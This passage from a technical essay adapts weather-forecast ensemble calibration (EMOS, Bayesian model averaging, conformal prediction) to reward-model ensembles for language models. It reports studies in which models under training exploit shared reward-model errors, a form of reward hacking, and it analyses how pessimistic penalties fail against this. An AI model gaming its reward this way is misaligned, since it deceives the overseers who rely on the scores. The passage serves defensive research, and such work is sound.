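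The singular-value ensembles from the previous section are a partial test of this idea, because their members start with random variations in the strengths of the base's own directions. Larger variations increased disagreement but made the ensemble much less accurate. Kwok and colleagues found, however, that pretrained networks are quite stable under small changes to their weights. Only a narrow range of perturbations may therefore be large enough to matter but small enough not to damage the model.

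Choosing what to perturb is also harder than in weather forecasting. The scientists who wrote the ECMWF's formulas knew which quantities were uncertain and could suggest plausible ranges, but nobody has a comparable list for a base model's weights. Developers could pretrain several small models separately, measure how much each layer's updates differ between them, and use those differences to decide how much to perturb each layer. This would still miss errors that the models share because they were trained on the same text.

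### A weather network trained 29 times

Retraining a neural weather model takes little enough computation that researchers can vary the whole model. For *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.1 billion weights to predict the weather six hours ahead. They repeated the training from scratch with different random starting weights and used 29 of the resulting networks. Training each one took 16 hours on 256 graphics processors, so all 29 took about 119,000 processor-hours.

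They also bred a perturbation for each network. They added smooth random noise to the 500-hectopascal height two steps before the forecast began, ran the network with and without it, and rescaled the difference separately in each hemisphere. They then repeated the process up to the starting time, now perturbing all 74 variables. They added the final pattern to the starting state to make one member and subtracted it to make another, for a total of 58 members.

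Combining the 29 networks with bred vectors brought the spread much closer to the right level than using either alone. Without bred vectors, the 29 networks had too little spread early in the forecast because they all started from the same state. One network with 58 bred perturbations had too little spread at three to five days, when errors in the model also mattered.

Mahesh and colleagues tested the combined ensemble on 2020, a year they had not used for training or tuning. For most variables, it still had too little spread early in the forecast, but its spread-error ratio approached 1 later. On a score that combines accuracy and spread, it was about 12–18 hours behind the ECMWF's ensemble for four of five variables and equal to it for the fifth.

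A much larger version used 128 bred perturbations for each network, which gave 7,424 members. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, 2024) reports that the truth fell outside this ensemble less often than outside the 58-member one. This is partly because the larger ensemble has more members. Even if both were perfectly reliable, the truth would fall outside the 58-member ensemble in 3.4% of cases and outside the 7,424-member ensemble in only 0.03%.

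Developers of reward models can fine-tune each of several base models more than once, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, and then measure how much of the disagreement comes from the base model. Suppose scores have a variance of 0.04 between members that share a base model, and differences between base models add 0.12, for a total of 0.16. Six members from one base model would have a variance of about 0.04. Two members from each of three base models would have an average variance of 0.136. This is still slightly low because some pairs share a base model, so developers should estimate the two parts separately and add them.

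### What each option costs

The table compares ways of producing five language models for an ensemble, assuming the developers do all the pretraining themselves. The percentages show spread, measured like a variance, relative to that of models trained from independent seeds. They come from the small byte-level models in the previous section.

| What differs | Pretraining runs | Evidence about disagreement |
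|---|---|---|
| New output layer on a frozen base | 1 | Considerable variation in one test, but members share the base's representations |
| Data order and seed in fine-tuning | 1 | 9–18% for LoRA adapters |
| Sample of preference data | 1 | Random halves did not make disagreement a significantly better guide to error |
| Pretraining after the first 62.5% | 2.5 | 25–38% |
| Pretraining after the first 12.5% | 4.5 | 66–72% |
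| All of pretraining | 5 | 100%, but still too little for the error |
| Model family | 5, or none if suitable models are available | Probably the most, but hard to interpret |

Giving each member its own output layer takes the least compute to run, because one pass through the base model serves every member. LoRA adapters also share the base weights, but each needs its own pass. Both methods save enough resources to be worth using in a larger design that has several base models and several members for each.

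Training each member on a different sample of the preference data takes little extra work and represents a real uncertainty. Random halves of the data do this only weakly because they resemble each other. Leaving out a different group of judges or kind of prompt for each member would probably create more relevant disagreement, although it could make each member less accurate on the part it lacks.

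For small ensembles, branching during pretraining saves too little compute to justify the lost spread. Five members that share the first 12.5% of their training lose about a third of the spread but save only 10% of the compute. Sharing 62.5% saves half the compute but loses most of the spread. How early the models separate affects the spread more than what the seed changes. In the byte-level models, changing the data order as well as the starting weights added only about 4% to the spread.

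The compute used to pretrain members separately could instead train one larger model. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons, the larger model had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total size or compute, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew. One pair of models with 371 million parameters each beat a single model of about twice the size trained on the same data, but only tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data with about the same compute. Ensembles did better on specialised text, where members disagreed more. A team that needs to measure uncertainty may accept a slightly higher loss, but it should compare the ensemble with the larger model it could have trained.

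### Mixing model families

If other developers have already released good base models, a team can use several of them without any pretraining. This resembles the oldest way of representing model error in weather forecasting, combining models from different centres. Leutbecher and Palmer explain that this approach depends on at least one model having the right approximation on any given occasion. Perturbing numbers inside a single model depends on some setting of those numbers being right. Stochastic physics doesn't depend on any fixed formula being right, because the same large-scale weather can produce different storms. Like the multi-centre approach, a reward ensemble built from several model families depends on at least one family giving a bad reply a low score.

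Multi-model seasonal forecasts were more reliable than single-model ones, particularly in the tropics. Leutbecher and Palmer say that such ensembles work because research centres developed their models almost independently. That independence is limited, however, because climate models share components.

Language models from different developers may share much of their training text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so replacing an old model with a better one from another company may add less diversity than expected.

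Counting families of related models is more useful than counting individual models. Suppose four members of an ensemble come from one family and two from another, and members of the same family make identical errors. If the two families' errors are independent and equally large, averaging all six members is only as good as averaging 1.8 independent models. Averaging within each family first and then across families raises this to 2. For models with the same architecture, the correlation between their weights can reveal a shared history. It was 0.94–0.97 for the byte-level models that separated after 62.5% of their training, but 0.37–0.58 for those that separated after 0.5%. A low correlation doesn't show that two models learned from different text.

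Families also differ in quality, and a weak member can add enough spread to hide an error that all the members share. Suppose a strong model has a squared error of 0.2, a weak one has a squared error of 1.0, and their errors are independent. Their average has a squared error of 0.3, so the strong model does better alone. The variance between them, corrected for ensemble size, is 0.9, three times the squared error of the average, so the spread is far too large. Now suppose they also share an error with a variance of 0.6. The squared error of the average rises to 0.9 and the spread-error ratio becomes 1, even though two thirds of the error is shared and most of the disagreement comes from the weak model. Replacing the weak model with one as good as the strong model would cut the corrected variance to 0.3 and the squared error to 0.7, and the ratio would fall to 0.65. Before relying on a mixed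 ensemble, testers should check each member's accuracy separately and recalculate the ratio without the weakest one.

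## Correcting the spread after training

Ensemble members will probably still share some error, however developers make them differ. Weather forecasters have had this problem with one ensemble after another, so they also correct the output, a step called postprocessing. They compare past forecasts with what happened, estimate how wrong the ensemble usually is, and adjust the next forecast. Postprocessing takes little computation and leaves the members unchanged, but it depends on having past cases that resemble the new ones.

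### Four numbers fitted to past forecasts

The most common method today is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which dates from 2005. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replaced the separate members with a bell curve. In its simplest form, the curve has

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

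The number a removes a constant bias, and b shrinks forecasts that are too extreme or stretches those that are not extreme enough. The constant c covers error that the spread doesn't capture, and d sets how much weight the spread gets. A large, reliable ensemble needs no correction, so it has a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1.

A computer searches for the four values that would have given the lowest average CRPS on past cases, with c and d at zero or above. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the score is

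CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Here z is the distance from the curve's mean to the truth divided by σ, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. If the mean is off by 1, the score is 0.89 for σ = 0.2, 0.60 for σ = 1 and 1.03 for σ = 4. The fit therefore avoids both too little and too much uncertainty.

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. They gave each member its own weight and refitted the coefficients every day on the latest 40 days of data. For air pressure, EMOS lowered the CRPS by 16% compared with correcting only the members' biases. The fitted d was mostly close to zero, so the correction made almost no use of the members' disagreement. But three of the five members were near-duplicates. When Gneiting and colleagues ruled out negative weights,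 the method dropped two of the three, and d was then mostly above zero. The redundant members had apparently hidden some of the link between spread and error, which could also happen in an ensemble of language models fine-tuned from the same base model.

The corrected spread also depends on the score used to fit it. The older method, maximum likelihood, penalises a miss roughly in proportion to the square of z, while the CRPS penalises it in proportion to z. Gneiting and colleagues prefer the CRPS because a few extreme misses affect it less. In their temperature forecasts, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with the CRPS. For a safeguard, however, the extreme misses may matter most. Jewson objects in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* that if an event has a 4% chance, scores of the CRPS type rate a forecast of 0% above one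 of 10%. Someone guarding against a rare harm would prefer the 10% forecast, so it is worth fitting with both scores and comparing the results on the worst cases.

### Bayesian model averaging and rank histograms

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, kept the members, corrected each one's bias and placed a bell curve around it. The forecast is an average of these curves, weighted by how often each member seemed to be the best in recent weeks. Its variance is the variance between members plus the variance of a single curve, which is constant. In two-day temperature forecasts, the range of the five members contained 28.7% of observations when it should have contained 66.7%. The corrected intervals contained 66.9% and were about twice as wide.

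This method can represent an ensemble whose members split into groups. In one forecast, two members predicted about 284 kelvin and three about 291, so the combined curve had two peaks. The observation, 292.6, was above every member's prediction but inside the 90% interval. The weights can also be used to find redundant members. One member received a weight of 0.03 because it was similar to a better one, and dropping it did not make the forecasts worse. Members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are interchangeable, so they should get equal weights.

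Forecasters can also turn a rank histogram of past forecasts into probabilities. In the invented U-shaped histogram from the section on testing, the truth fell below all five members in a third of cases and above all five in another third. Forecasters would therefore assign a third of the probability to values below the lowest member of the next ensemble and a third to values above the highest. The histogram doesn't show how far outside the members the truth usually fell, so they have to assume a shape for the tails.

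ECMWF tried several ways of calibrating its own forecasts and got the best results from EMOS for every quantity it tested.

### A wind forecast that usually missed

Baran and Lerch (2014), in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, corrected ECMWF forecasts of the next day's highest wind speed at 228 German weather stations. Over a year, the range of the 50 members should have contained 96.1% of observations but contained only 43.4% (45.0% by another count in the same paper). Wind speeds can't be negative and are sometimes very high, so they tried several other curves in place of the bell curve, fitting each to data from the previous 20 days.

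| Forecast | Observations inside the interval | Average width, metres per second | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ensemble | 43.4% | 1.80 | 1.263 |
| EMOS, bell curve cut off at zero | 92.2% | 6.39 | 1.045 |
| EMOS, log-normal curve | 93.2% | 6.91 | 1.037 |
| EMOS, extreme-value curve | 94.8% | 8.22 | 1.034 |
| Recent observations only | 95.8% | 11.91 | 1.550 |

The correction lowered the CRPS by 17–18% but the root-mean-square error by only about 4%, so most of the benefit came from better estimates of uncertainty. It made the intervals roughly four times as wide, and observations still fell outside them slightly too often. In the version with the extreme-value curve, the width depended on the average wind speed forecast and not on the members' spread, yet this version scored as well as those that used the spread. This isn't a clean test, because the curves also have different shapes,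 but it suggests that the spread added little here.

The 43.4% partly reflects a mismatch between forecast and observation. The model divided the atmosphere into cells about 33 kilometres wide, and Baran and Lerch interpolated between grid points to estimate the wind at each station. A hill or a row of buildings can change the wind at a station without changing the average over the surrounding area. *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts* gives this mismatch and faults in the model as likely reasons why spread looks too small at individual sites.

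Human ratings involve a similar choice. If a safeguard needs the average judgement of many people but the team fits EMOS to single ratings, c will include the disagreement between people. The resulting spread is right for predicting one person's rating but too wide for predicting the average.

### Multiplying and adding

The simplest correction multiplies every variance by the same number. In the earlier example of five members with a shared error, the average variance was 0.25, or 0.30 after correction for ensemble size, and the squared error was 0.80. Multiplying the corrected variance by 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 makes it equal the squared error on average, but this method can fail badly when members share errors.

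Suppose the members nearly agree on a reply, with a variance of 0.01. The multiplier gives a standard deviation of √(2.67 × 0.012) = 0.18. The shared error still has a variance of 0.75, so the typical error is about 0.87, nearly five times that standard deviation.

If the shared error is equally large on every reply, the expected squared error is 0.75 plus a fifth of the variance between members, because averaging five members removes four fifths of their individual error. In EMOS terms, c is 0.75 and d is 0.20. The table compares this with the multiplier and with adding 0.50 to the size-corrected variance, which also gives the right average.

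| Variance between members | Standard deviation after multiplying by 2.67 | After adding 0.50 | With c = 0.75 and d = 0.20 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

The multiplier also overstates the uncertainty where the members disagree most, nearly doubling it. A penalty based on it would therefore reject good replies there and let bad ones through where the members agree. Walt and colleagues' weather model still had a milder form of this fault after they widened its spread.

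Jewson, in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, calls this the spread-inflation problem. A single multiplier has to set both the average uncertainty and how much it varies from case to case. Adjusting the forecast with a rank histogram has the same problem. Jewson considers the case where the spread carries no information. A good correction would ignore it and rely on past errors alone. EMOS can do this by setting d to zero, but a multiplier can't, and neither can Bayesian model averaging, which always includes the variance between members.

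Jewson compared the options on a year of ECMWF temperature forecasts for Heathrow airport. Both the uncorrected spread and the spread multiplied by a constant did worse than assuming the same uncertainty every day. A constant plus a multiple of the spread did slightly better than constant uncertainty, but the improvement was too small to confirm on new data. After this correction, the predicted uncertainty varied by only 5–20% of its average. Jewson advised ignoring the spread until better evidence appeared. One year at one station is too little evidence to show whether the spread is useful in weather forecasts generally, let alone in reward models, but a team should include constant uncertainty as a baseline.

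A small d doesn't prove that members share errors, because a variance estimated from five members is noisy. Even for a reliable five-member ensemble, the best fit gives the noisy spread less weight and puts some of the uncertainty into c.

Adding a constant also can't identify the replies with large shared errors. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.05 on nine tenths of replies and 7.05 on the rest, which again averages 0.75. With c = 0.75, every reply gets a standard deviation of at least 0.87, but the typical shared error is 0.22 on most replies and 2.66 on the rest. The average variance is right, but the spread is too wide for most replies and much too narrow for the others. The constant also leaves the ranking of replies by spread unchanged, so it doesn't help a human reviewer choose which to check. The correction needs another predictor of error to do that, such as the reply's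 length or its distance from the preference data.

### When more spread makes a forecast worse

A team could also add random noise to its members until the ensemble passes the spread-error test. Dirkson and Buehner warn that this can make forecasts worse, as in their example of an ensemble that looked too narrow only because it exaggerated every forecast.

The harm shows in extreme cases, such as the highest 5% of true values. If all the distributions are bell curves, the original ensemble gives values in this range an average probability of 20.5%, about four times the correct 5%, and the added noise raises it to 22.2%. The CRPS still improves slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56, so it doesn't reflect this harm. EMOS does much better here because it can also change b. It would set b to 0.5 and the variance to 0.10, lowering the CRPS to 0.18.

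It is therefore important to fit the mean and the variance together. Dirkson and Buehner also found that, across the unbiased ensembles they examined, the right correction reduced the spread whenever it was larger than the error. The comparison between spread and error is ambiguous only when it suggests that the spread should be increased.

### Fitting the correction to reward models

A team can fit a, b, c and d to a reward ensemble using labelled replies that no member saw in training, but it needs a separate labelled set to check the result. As in the earlier tests, it should use score differences and put them on the scale of the ratings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the team can estimate the average squared error to within about 10% from 200 independent cases, which is enough for a rough value of c. Estimating d takes more cases, because d depends on how the error changes with the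 spread.

In *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, Wilks and Hamill found that the amount of training data generally mattered more than the choice of method. With one year of past temperature forecasts, assuming constant uncertainty worked better overall than using the spread, but with 25 years the spread became useful. Training on 15 or 25 years made forecasts about as good as those made one day closer to the date with only one or two years of training data. For unusually low temperatures, however, the spread was worth using in most cases even with little data. A team with few labels should probably start by assuming constant uncertainty (d = 0), then check whether the spread helps on the worst replies.

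A single value of *a* may not be enough. Jewson's largest improvement came from letting the correction vary with the season, mainly because the bias was seasonal. For reward models, the equivalent is to fit a separate *a* for each kind of task, as long as each kind has enough labels.

Some safeguards require individual ensemble members rather than a probability distribution. Gneiting and colleagues suggest using evenly spaced quantiles of the corrected distribution as the members. For five members, these are the values with one sixth, two sixths, and so on up to five sixths of the probability below them. The lowest is 0.97 standard deviations below the mean.

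### Recalibrating classifiers after pooling

For a classifier, the team should calibrate the pooled prediction, even if it has already calibrated each member. Suppose harmful and harmless replies are equally common, and two members each give an 80% chance that a reply is harmful. Their average of 80% is right if they relied on the same evidence, but too low if they relied on independent evidence, which together implies a 94% chance. The correction depends on how much the members have in common, which is hard to know without testing the pooled prediction.

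A common method divides the pooled log-odds by a number T fitted on labelled cases. If pooled log-odds of 2 imply that 88% of people prefer reply A but only 73% do, T should be 2, which reduces the log-odds to 1 and the predicted share to 73%.

This makes the probabilities right on average but doesn't measure the ensemble's uncertainty. One choice per pair can't show whether 73% is right for every such pair or only on average, so fitting c and d for a classifier requires repeated labels of the same cases.

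### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an interval or a bound with a guaranteed success rate, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or that the ensemble's spread is accurate. Suppose a team has 199 labelled replies and wants a lower bound on the true score that holds 95% of the time. It subtracts the true score from the ensemble mean for each reply, sorts the differences and takes the 190th smallest. If that difference is 1.4, the bound for a new reply is its ensemble mean minus 1.4.

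The proof uses the same counting argument as the rank histogram. If the new reply is exchangeable with the old ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. The team can also divide each difference by the corrected standard deviation first, which makes the allowance larger where EMOS predicts more error. If the spread doesn't help predict the error, the bound still holds but will be less precise.

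The guarantee applies to all replies taken together, so a 95% bound could hold on every ordinary reply and fail on every dangerous one, if the dangerous replies made up 5% of the total. Very high success rates also require many labelled cases, at least 999 for a bound that fails at most once in a thousand times.

Selecting replies by their scores also breaks exchangeability. A bound fitted on ordinary replies may fail on the highest-scoring of 64, because that reply's score is more likely to be an overestimate. The team can restore the guarantee by fitting the bound on replies selected the same way, each for a new prompt from the same source.

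If the mix of questions changes but the ensemble's errors on each kind of question stay the same, the team can reweight its labelled cases. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the labelled cases but 20% of the questions in use. Each labelled medical case then gets a weight of 4, and each other case a weight of 0.84. This works if the weights are accurate, but it can't correct for a kind of reply that is missing from the labelled cases. Another approach adjusts the bound as new labels arrive, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. This controls the failure rate only over the long run, and only where someone keeps checking the outcomes.

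Researchers are now adapting these methods to language models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with changes in the kind of input. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) deals with changes in the model once it is in use. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines adaptation to changing data with rules for when a language model should decline to make a decision.

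### When past errors stop being a guide

All these corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes how upgrades to a weather model break this assumption. The best remedy is to run the new model on many years of past weather, producing a long archive of "reforecasts" from a single system. This takes so much computation that centres have to weigh it against improving the model. Many centres instead fit the correction on a moving window of recent forecasts, but corrected forecasts can then get worse for a while after an upgrade. For rare events, a long archive that includes model changes may be better than a short, consistent one.

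The equivalent of reforecasting is easier with reward models than with weather models. After retraining an ensemble, a team can rescore all its old labelled replies with little compute. But those replies came from earlier language models, and a language model trained against the ensemble will produce new kinds of reply that nobody has labelled yet.

Suppose the team fits c = 0.75 and d = 0.20 before reinforcement learning, and training then leads to replies on which the shared error has a variance of 4. If the members disagree as much as before, the corrected standard deviation stays at 0.89 while the typical error rises to about 2. The new errors will probably be mostly overestimates, because training rewards overestimates, so a will be wrong too. Refitting on the old replies would give the same coefficients.

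The team therefore needs fresh labels during training. At each checkpoint, it can have people judge a random sample of new replies, compare the errors with those the correction predicted, and refit the correction on recent samples. If the errors keep exceeding the predictions, each refit will be out of date by the time the next stage of training begins, which is a good reason to pause training.

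## Setting a pessimistic penalty when the spread is too small

A safeguard usually has to score a reply before anyone has labelled it, so its caution depends on the members' own scores. Most developers use one of three rules. For scores r₁ to rₙ with mean m and standard deviation s, these are

lowest score: min(r₁, …, rₙ)

standard-deviation rule: m − k × s

variance rule: m − λ × s²

where the developers choose k or λ. Every rule leaves a margin below the mean, and the margin shrinks with the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the centre and the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below it. The lowest score therefore behaves roughly like the standard-deviation rule, with the number of members setting k.

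The variance rule is more sensitive to a narrow spread than the other rules. If the spread is half what it should be, the variance rule leaves a quarter of the intended margin, while the others leave half. Its λ also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles s but quadruples s², so a λ that works for one reward model may be wrong for another.

These rules all assume that models disagree when they are wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this assumption explicitly for a related method, requiring the expected error in the reward to be no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement among models and among human annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments, but shared errors violate the assumption.

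### A formula for the size of the penalty

Developers often find λ by trial and error, but Hahami and colleagues derive it. The adversary they imagine, who shifts weight towards the lower scores at a cost, leads to the pessimistic score

−β × log[average of exp(−rᵢ/β)]

where a smaller β makes the adversary stronger. For scores that follow a bell curve, this equals m − s²/(2β), so λ is 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original during reinforcement learning, which leaves nothing to tune.

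For the five scores between 1.9 and 2.3 in the first section, β = 0.1 gives 2.02 by the exact formula and 1.98 by the bell-curve version. Both are far above the true score of −1.0. Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve version for small ensembles, which have too few members to show the shape of the distribution in detail. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%.

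They also point out that a λ found by trial and error may have been compensating for a spread of the wrong size. A λ from the formula can't compensate for this, so the spread has to be accurate. If a large ensemble has a spread-error ratio of 0.58, its variance is a third of its squared error, and the formula subtracts only a third of what it should.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a decision to guard against the worst case. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower score. When Hahami and colleagues replace the adversary with a Bayesian average over the possible rewards, the penalty becomes a bonus, and an uncertain reply scores m + s²/(2β).

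### How often the margin fails

A rule fails on a reply if its pessimistic score is still above the true value. For a reliable five-member ensemble, the lowest-score rule fails one time in six, because the true value is equally likely to take any of the six ranks in the rank histogram and the rule fails only at the lowest. The table, which assumes normal distributions, compares reliable ensembles with the earlier example, where the shared error has a variance of 0.75 and each individual error has a variance of 0.25.

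| Rule | Failures, reliable ensemble | Failures, mostly shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 5 members | 17% | 27% |
| Lowest of 50 members | 2% | 10% |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations, 5 members | 7% | 16% |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations, very many members | 2.3% | 12% |

With five members, even a reliable ensemble will exceed a margin of two standard deviations more often than the 2.3% expected under a normal distribution, partly because the estimated standard deviation is sometimes much too small by chance. Adding members solves this problem but does not help with errors the members share.

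For a very large ensemble, the failure rate is the area under the standard bell curve to the right of k times the spread-error ratio. In the example, this is the area to the right of 2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.15, or 12%. Bringing it back to 2.3% would require k = 3.5. The results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggested a ratio of roughly 0.10 to 0.14 for LoRA members predicting text. At those ratios, a margin of two standard deviations would fail about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for no margin. A failure rate of 2.3% would require k between 14 and 20.

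### Choosing the best of a thousand replies

Those failure rates apply to replies picked at random, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select for high scores. Suppose a system generates 1,000 equally good replies and a very large ensemble scores them. Each member's own errors average out, so the mean scores differ only because of the shared errors, which have a standard deviation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 and are independent from one reply to the next.

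The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the centre, so the winning reply's score is about 2.8 too high. The spread is 0.5, so subtracting two standard deviations lowers the score by 1.0 and leaves it about 1.8 above the true value.

| Replies to choose from | Winner's average shared error | Average overestimate after the margin | Failures |
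|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.89 | −0.11 | 41% |
| 16 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 64 | 2.03 | 1.03 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.81 | 1.81 | Almost all |

A common shortcut estimates the highest of n draws as √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) warns that this works only for large n. For four draws, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, but it is still useful as an upper limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the winner's average overestimate is at most √(2v ln n), where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean, provided that large errors are no more common than in a bell curve. The limit here is 3.2, and it holds even when the replies differ in quality or their errors are related.

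The worst case is when all the replies are equally good. If true quality also varies, with a variance of 1.0 and no relation to the errors, the winner's mean score is on average 4.3 higher than a typical reply's. Better quality accounts for 2.5 of this and shared error for 1.8, so the pessimistic score still overstates the winner's quality by 0.8.

Only scoring errors that differ between replies to a prompt can affect which reply is selected, because errors common to all of them cancel out. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every score can't change which reply is selected. It can only change whether the system uses that reply or does something else, such as asking a person.

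### Why success on ordinary replies does not carry over

A margin's success rate on random replies averages over both overestimates and underestimates, but a search for high scores tends to find the replies with the largest overestimates. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same problem with drug candidates, where intervals that are right for most candidates may be right far less often for the promising ones that researchers choose to study further.

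In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), a standard optimisation method's intervals were fairly reliable on random test points, but their success rate varied widely on the points the method chose to try next. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) explains that the old and new cases are no longer independent, because the training data influence which cases the model will face, and adapts conformal prediction to this situation.

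A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from randomly assigned treatments. The line is accurate and calibrated overall, but none of the benefit it predicts for the top-ranked treatment is real.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it did better on a small test. The final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that test than on new questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. A longer test helped because the error came from having few questions.

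### A good result with a synthetic reward

Coste and colleagues tested the pessimistic rules under heavy optimisation. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label pairs of replies. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, with 44 million parameters per model in the main experiments.

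With the flipped labels, choosing the best of up to 12,500 replies by the members' plain average score eventually made the true reward fall. The lowest-score and variance rules did not lead to such a fall. All the ensemble methods improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original language model prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the weight had to be 20 times larger, and performance dropped.

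The members' disagreement helps explain this success. With flipped labels, training against the plain average increased the variance between members about 2.5-fold, while training with the variance rule increased it by only about 20%. Against the plain average, the language model apparently exploited errors on which the members disagreed, and a penalty on disagreement can remove those.

### Why real preferences gave a worse result

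Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that when a synthetic labeller defines the truth, its own mistakes can't count as errors, whereas bad habits that every ensemble member learns from human labellers can. Random flips of the labels are also easier to average out than these habits, because they don't favour a particular kind of reply.

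The amount of optimisation may also matter. Coste and colleagues tracked the reward during training runs, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. They note that a language model partway through training may not yet have reached the highest score possible at its distance from the original. Their training also produced reward hacks that all the ensemble members scored highly.

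Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a larger ensemble doesn't prevent this. As the number of members n grows, the result of ideal training gets closer to the result of training on the average of all possible members, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking if that average is right, but the trained model ends up with any bias the average has.

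Combining models from different families doesn't guarantee a solution either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four models from different families, one of which was the model in training. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average judgement continued to improve. Training on the lowest of the four judgements, which was not tried, might have worked better.

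### Dividing by the variance

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) subtract a weighted average reward for the prompt from each reply's reward, then divide the result by the variance between ensemble members. They aim to reduce the risk that training makes a language model worse.

They trained two language models with a 20-member reward ensemble and treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth. The table shows the risk at the setting that let each model move furthest from its original version.

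| Method | Risk, Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) | Risk, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No use of variance | 38% | 64% |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.1 | 37% | 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 25% | 5% |

The variance rule made almost no difference, and a larger λ does not always help. In a simulation with 100 options and known variances, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the risk from 20% to 33%.

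Dividing rewards by the variance requires only the relative sizes of the variances to be right. If a narrow ensemble makes every variance too small by the same factor, the division makes every reward larger by that factor. With a fixed limit on how far the language model may move, the direction of training stays the same.

Errors shared by the members can still distort the method's weights. Suppose the members' variance is 0.01 on one reply and 0.25 on another. The method gives the first reply's reward 25 times as much weight. If the members also share an error with a variance of 0.75 on each reply, the total variances are 0.76 and 1.00, and the first reply's reward should get only 1.3 times as much weight. The theory behind the method assumes that reward errors average zero, but they would not if, for example, the members shared a preference for long replies.

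### Penalising unusual replies

A penalty can also be based on prediction error instead of disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical replies. They subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward, which penalizes unusual replies because the network predicts them less accurately.

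When a language model chose the best of 512 answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 71.5% with the reward model alone and 81.1% with the penalty. On harder reasoning tasks, unlike those used to train the small network, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks.

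This penalty can catch errors that all members make when they extrapolate far from their training data. It is less likely to catch a confident, ordinary-looking reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. It can also penalise a good reply just because it is unusual.

### What a larger k costs

Raising k to compensate for a narrow spread can lead to worse choices. Suppose reply A has a true score of 3.0, and the members' scores for it average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Reply B has a true score of 0, but because of a shared error the members' scores for it average 2.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

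With k = 1, the pessimistic scores are 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, so the system picks A, the good reply. With k = 2, the scores are 1.0 and 1.8, so it picks B, the bad one. Raising k lowered B's score by only 0.1 but lowered A's by 1.0, even though A was the reply that the members had scored correctly.

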